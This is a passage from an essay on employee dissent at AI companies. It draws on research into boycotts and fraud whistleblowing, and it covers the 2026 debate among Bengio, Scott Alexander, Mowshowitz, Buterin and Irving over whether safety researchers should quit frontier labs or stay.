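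The comparison with fraud has a serious limit, because an accountant can show that the books are false, while a researcher who thinks a future model could escape human control has only a forecast. The exit agreements resembled fraud cases most closely because the disputed fact was in writing. Frances Haugen also had written evidence in 2021, because she copied Facebook's internal research before leaving. According to one company slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first reports. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) compares Haugen to Coxon, but Coxon published no documents.

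### When companies give in to boycotts

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied the 133 boycotts, against 177 companies, that five national American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Boycotts that never reached a national newspaper presumably did worse, so a quarter is a generous estimate for protest in general.

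*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes between protests that interfere with a company's business directly and those that damage its image through the media. Damage to a company's image seems to matter more for modern boycotts, which often fail to change what customers buy. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies gave in more often when a boycott received heavy coverage, and that coverage had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had already declined.

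OpenAI's position in May 2024 fits this pattern closely. It was still recovering from the board crisis, Leike had just attacked it, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. It conceded within days. Coxon's case fits badly, even though his warning received enormous coverage and the companies' agents had just caused alarm. The obvious difference is the size of the demand, since boycotters typically want a company to drop a supplier, an advertisement or a policy, and few ask it to slow down its whole business.

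King also found that boycotts of highly admired companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies missing from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, so admired companies have a stronger reason to concede early. If this holds for AI, dissent works best against the companies that care most about looking responsible, which may be the ones that least need pressure from builders. Anthropic removed its non-disparagement terms within weeks of OpenAI's scandal, while Meta and xAI had published no protection for employees who criticize them by January 2026.

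*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies significantly increased their public claims of good conduct, which it interprets as a way to dilute bad publicity. AI companies have reason to do the same, so a safety pledge made in the week of a scandal is poor evidence that the company has changed its practices.

By 2017 King was less sure that protest worked as well as it once had. He told Northwestern University that companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public could no longer concentrate on one controversy for long. The Senate's interest in AI safety lasted about three weeks after Coxon's posts.

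### Few cases and many causes

A dozen cases are too few to show which features matter. If each of six features were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and most have never occurred. The features also tend to occur together. The campaign against OpenAI's exit agreements had a precise target, an easy remedy, documents, a large personal risk and a run of bad publicity, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have succeeded if one of these had been missing.

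Hindsight makes this worse, because it is easy to call a request achievable once somebody has achieved it. In 2018, few people outside Google would have predicted that it would abandon a Pentagon contract because staff objected. Dyck and colleagues reduced this problem by having at least two people classify each fraud independently, then classifying all of them again a year later without looking at the earlier answers. Nobody appears to have classified warnings about AI as carefully.

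The largest gap in the evidence is private dissent. If an engineer tells her manager that a feature is unsafe, the public never hears about it, whether the manager removes the feature or ignores her and she gives up. In most known cases, private objections had already failed, so these cases probably make quiet persuasion look less effective than it is. But some failures also stayed hidden because of the kind of contract that Kokotajlo refused to sign.

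### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research, and he asked staff at these companies to consider whether they were doing the same. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claims that America had to beat China and that each company had to win because only it would behave morally.

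Bengio conceded that there are reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also had an interest in their leaving, because he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that such groups lacked "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. But the people he was addressing benefit too, since researchers who quit can keep working on the problem elsewhere.

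Three weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a broader position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes its supporters as wanting careful companies to stop and careful employees to quit whether or not anyone else does, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. That last part doesn't quite fit Bengio, who has a plan, though an unproven one.

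Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it may well fail and that the world also needs a Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that take safety seriously stay ahead until they are very close to building superintelligence. Then they pause together and use their lead to make the AI safe, releasing it just before a less careful competitor catches up. A six-month lead would give them six months for this work, but if careful employees have left by then, they might have only four months and fewer good researchers. Alexander would therefore rather not weaken Plan C for a tiny improvement in Plan A's chances.

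Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the strongest part of this argument, that a global pause probably won't happen and that somebody should prepare for failure. But in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he expected reasonable versions of quitting and speaking out to help even Plan C on balance, and thought it obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm have an effect. Coxon's case supports him if the aim is awareness. There is much less evidence that resignations change products, company rules or laws.

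Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he used a test from Alexander's own earlier essays and asked whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. He argued that Plan C fails this test because any company or country that thinks it is the good one can use the same reasoning to go faster. This is a strong objection, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with founders who distrusted whoever was ahead. Alexander could answer that some companies are more careful than others and that refusing to distinguish between them helps the worst.

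Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against the weakest version of a pause. Irving proposed in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that one company stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. The company would keep its people and could define the pause to suit its own teams. Four weeks later, Anthropic's six-week delay somewhat resembled this proposal, though its smaller-scale research continued and there is no evidence that it took the idea from Irving.

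Whether an individual should stay or leave depends partly on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into making models more capable. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its work on making models safer, unless Bengio is right that such work mostly helps it release its next model. Joe Benton left Anthropic but stayed in the field. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains that he was moving to METR because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. METR's evaluators can see inside Anthropic without depending on it for their salaries.

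Employees have the most power while they still work at a company and many of them might leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023, and they got Altman reinstated. No group of that size is known to have threatened to leave an AI company over safety.
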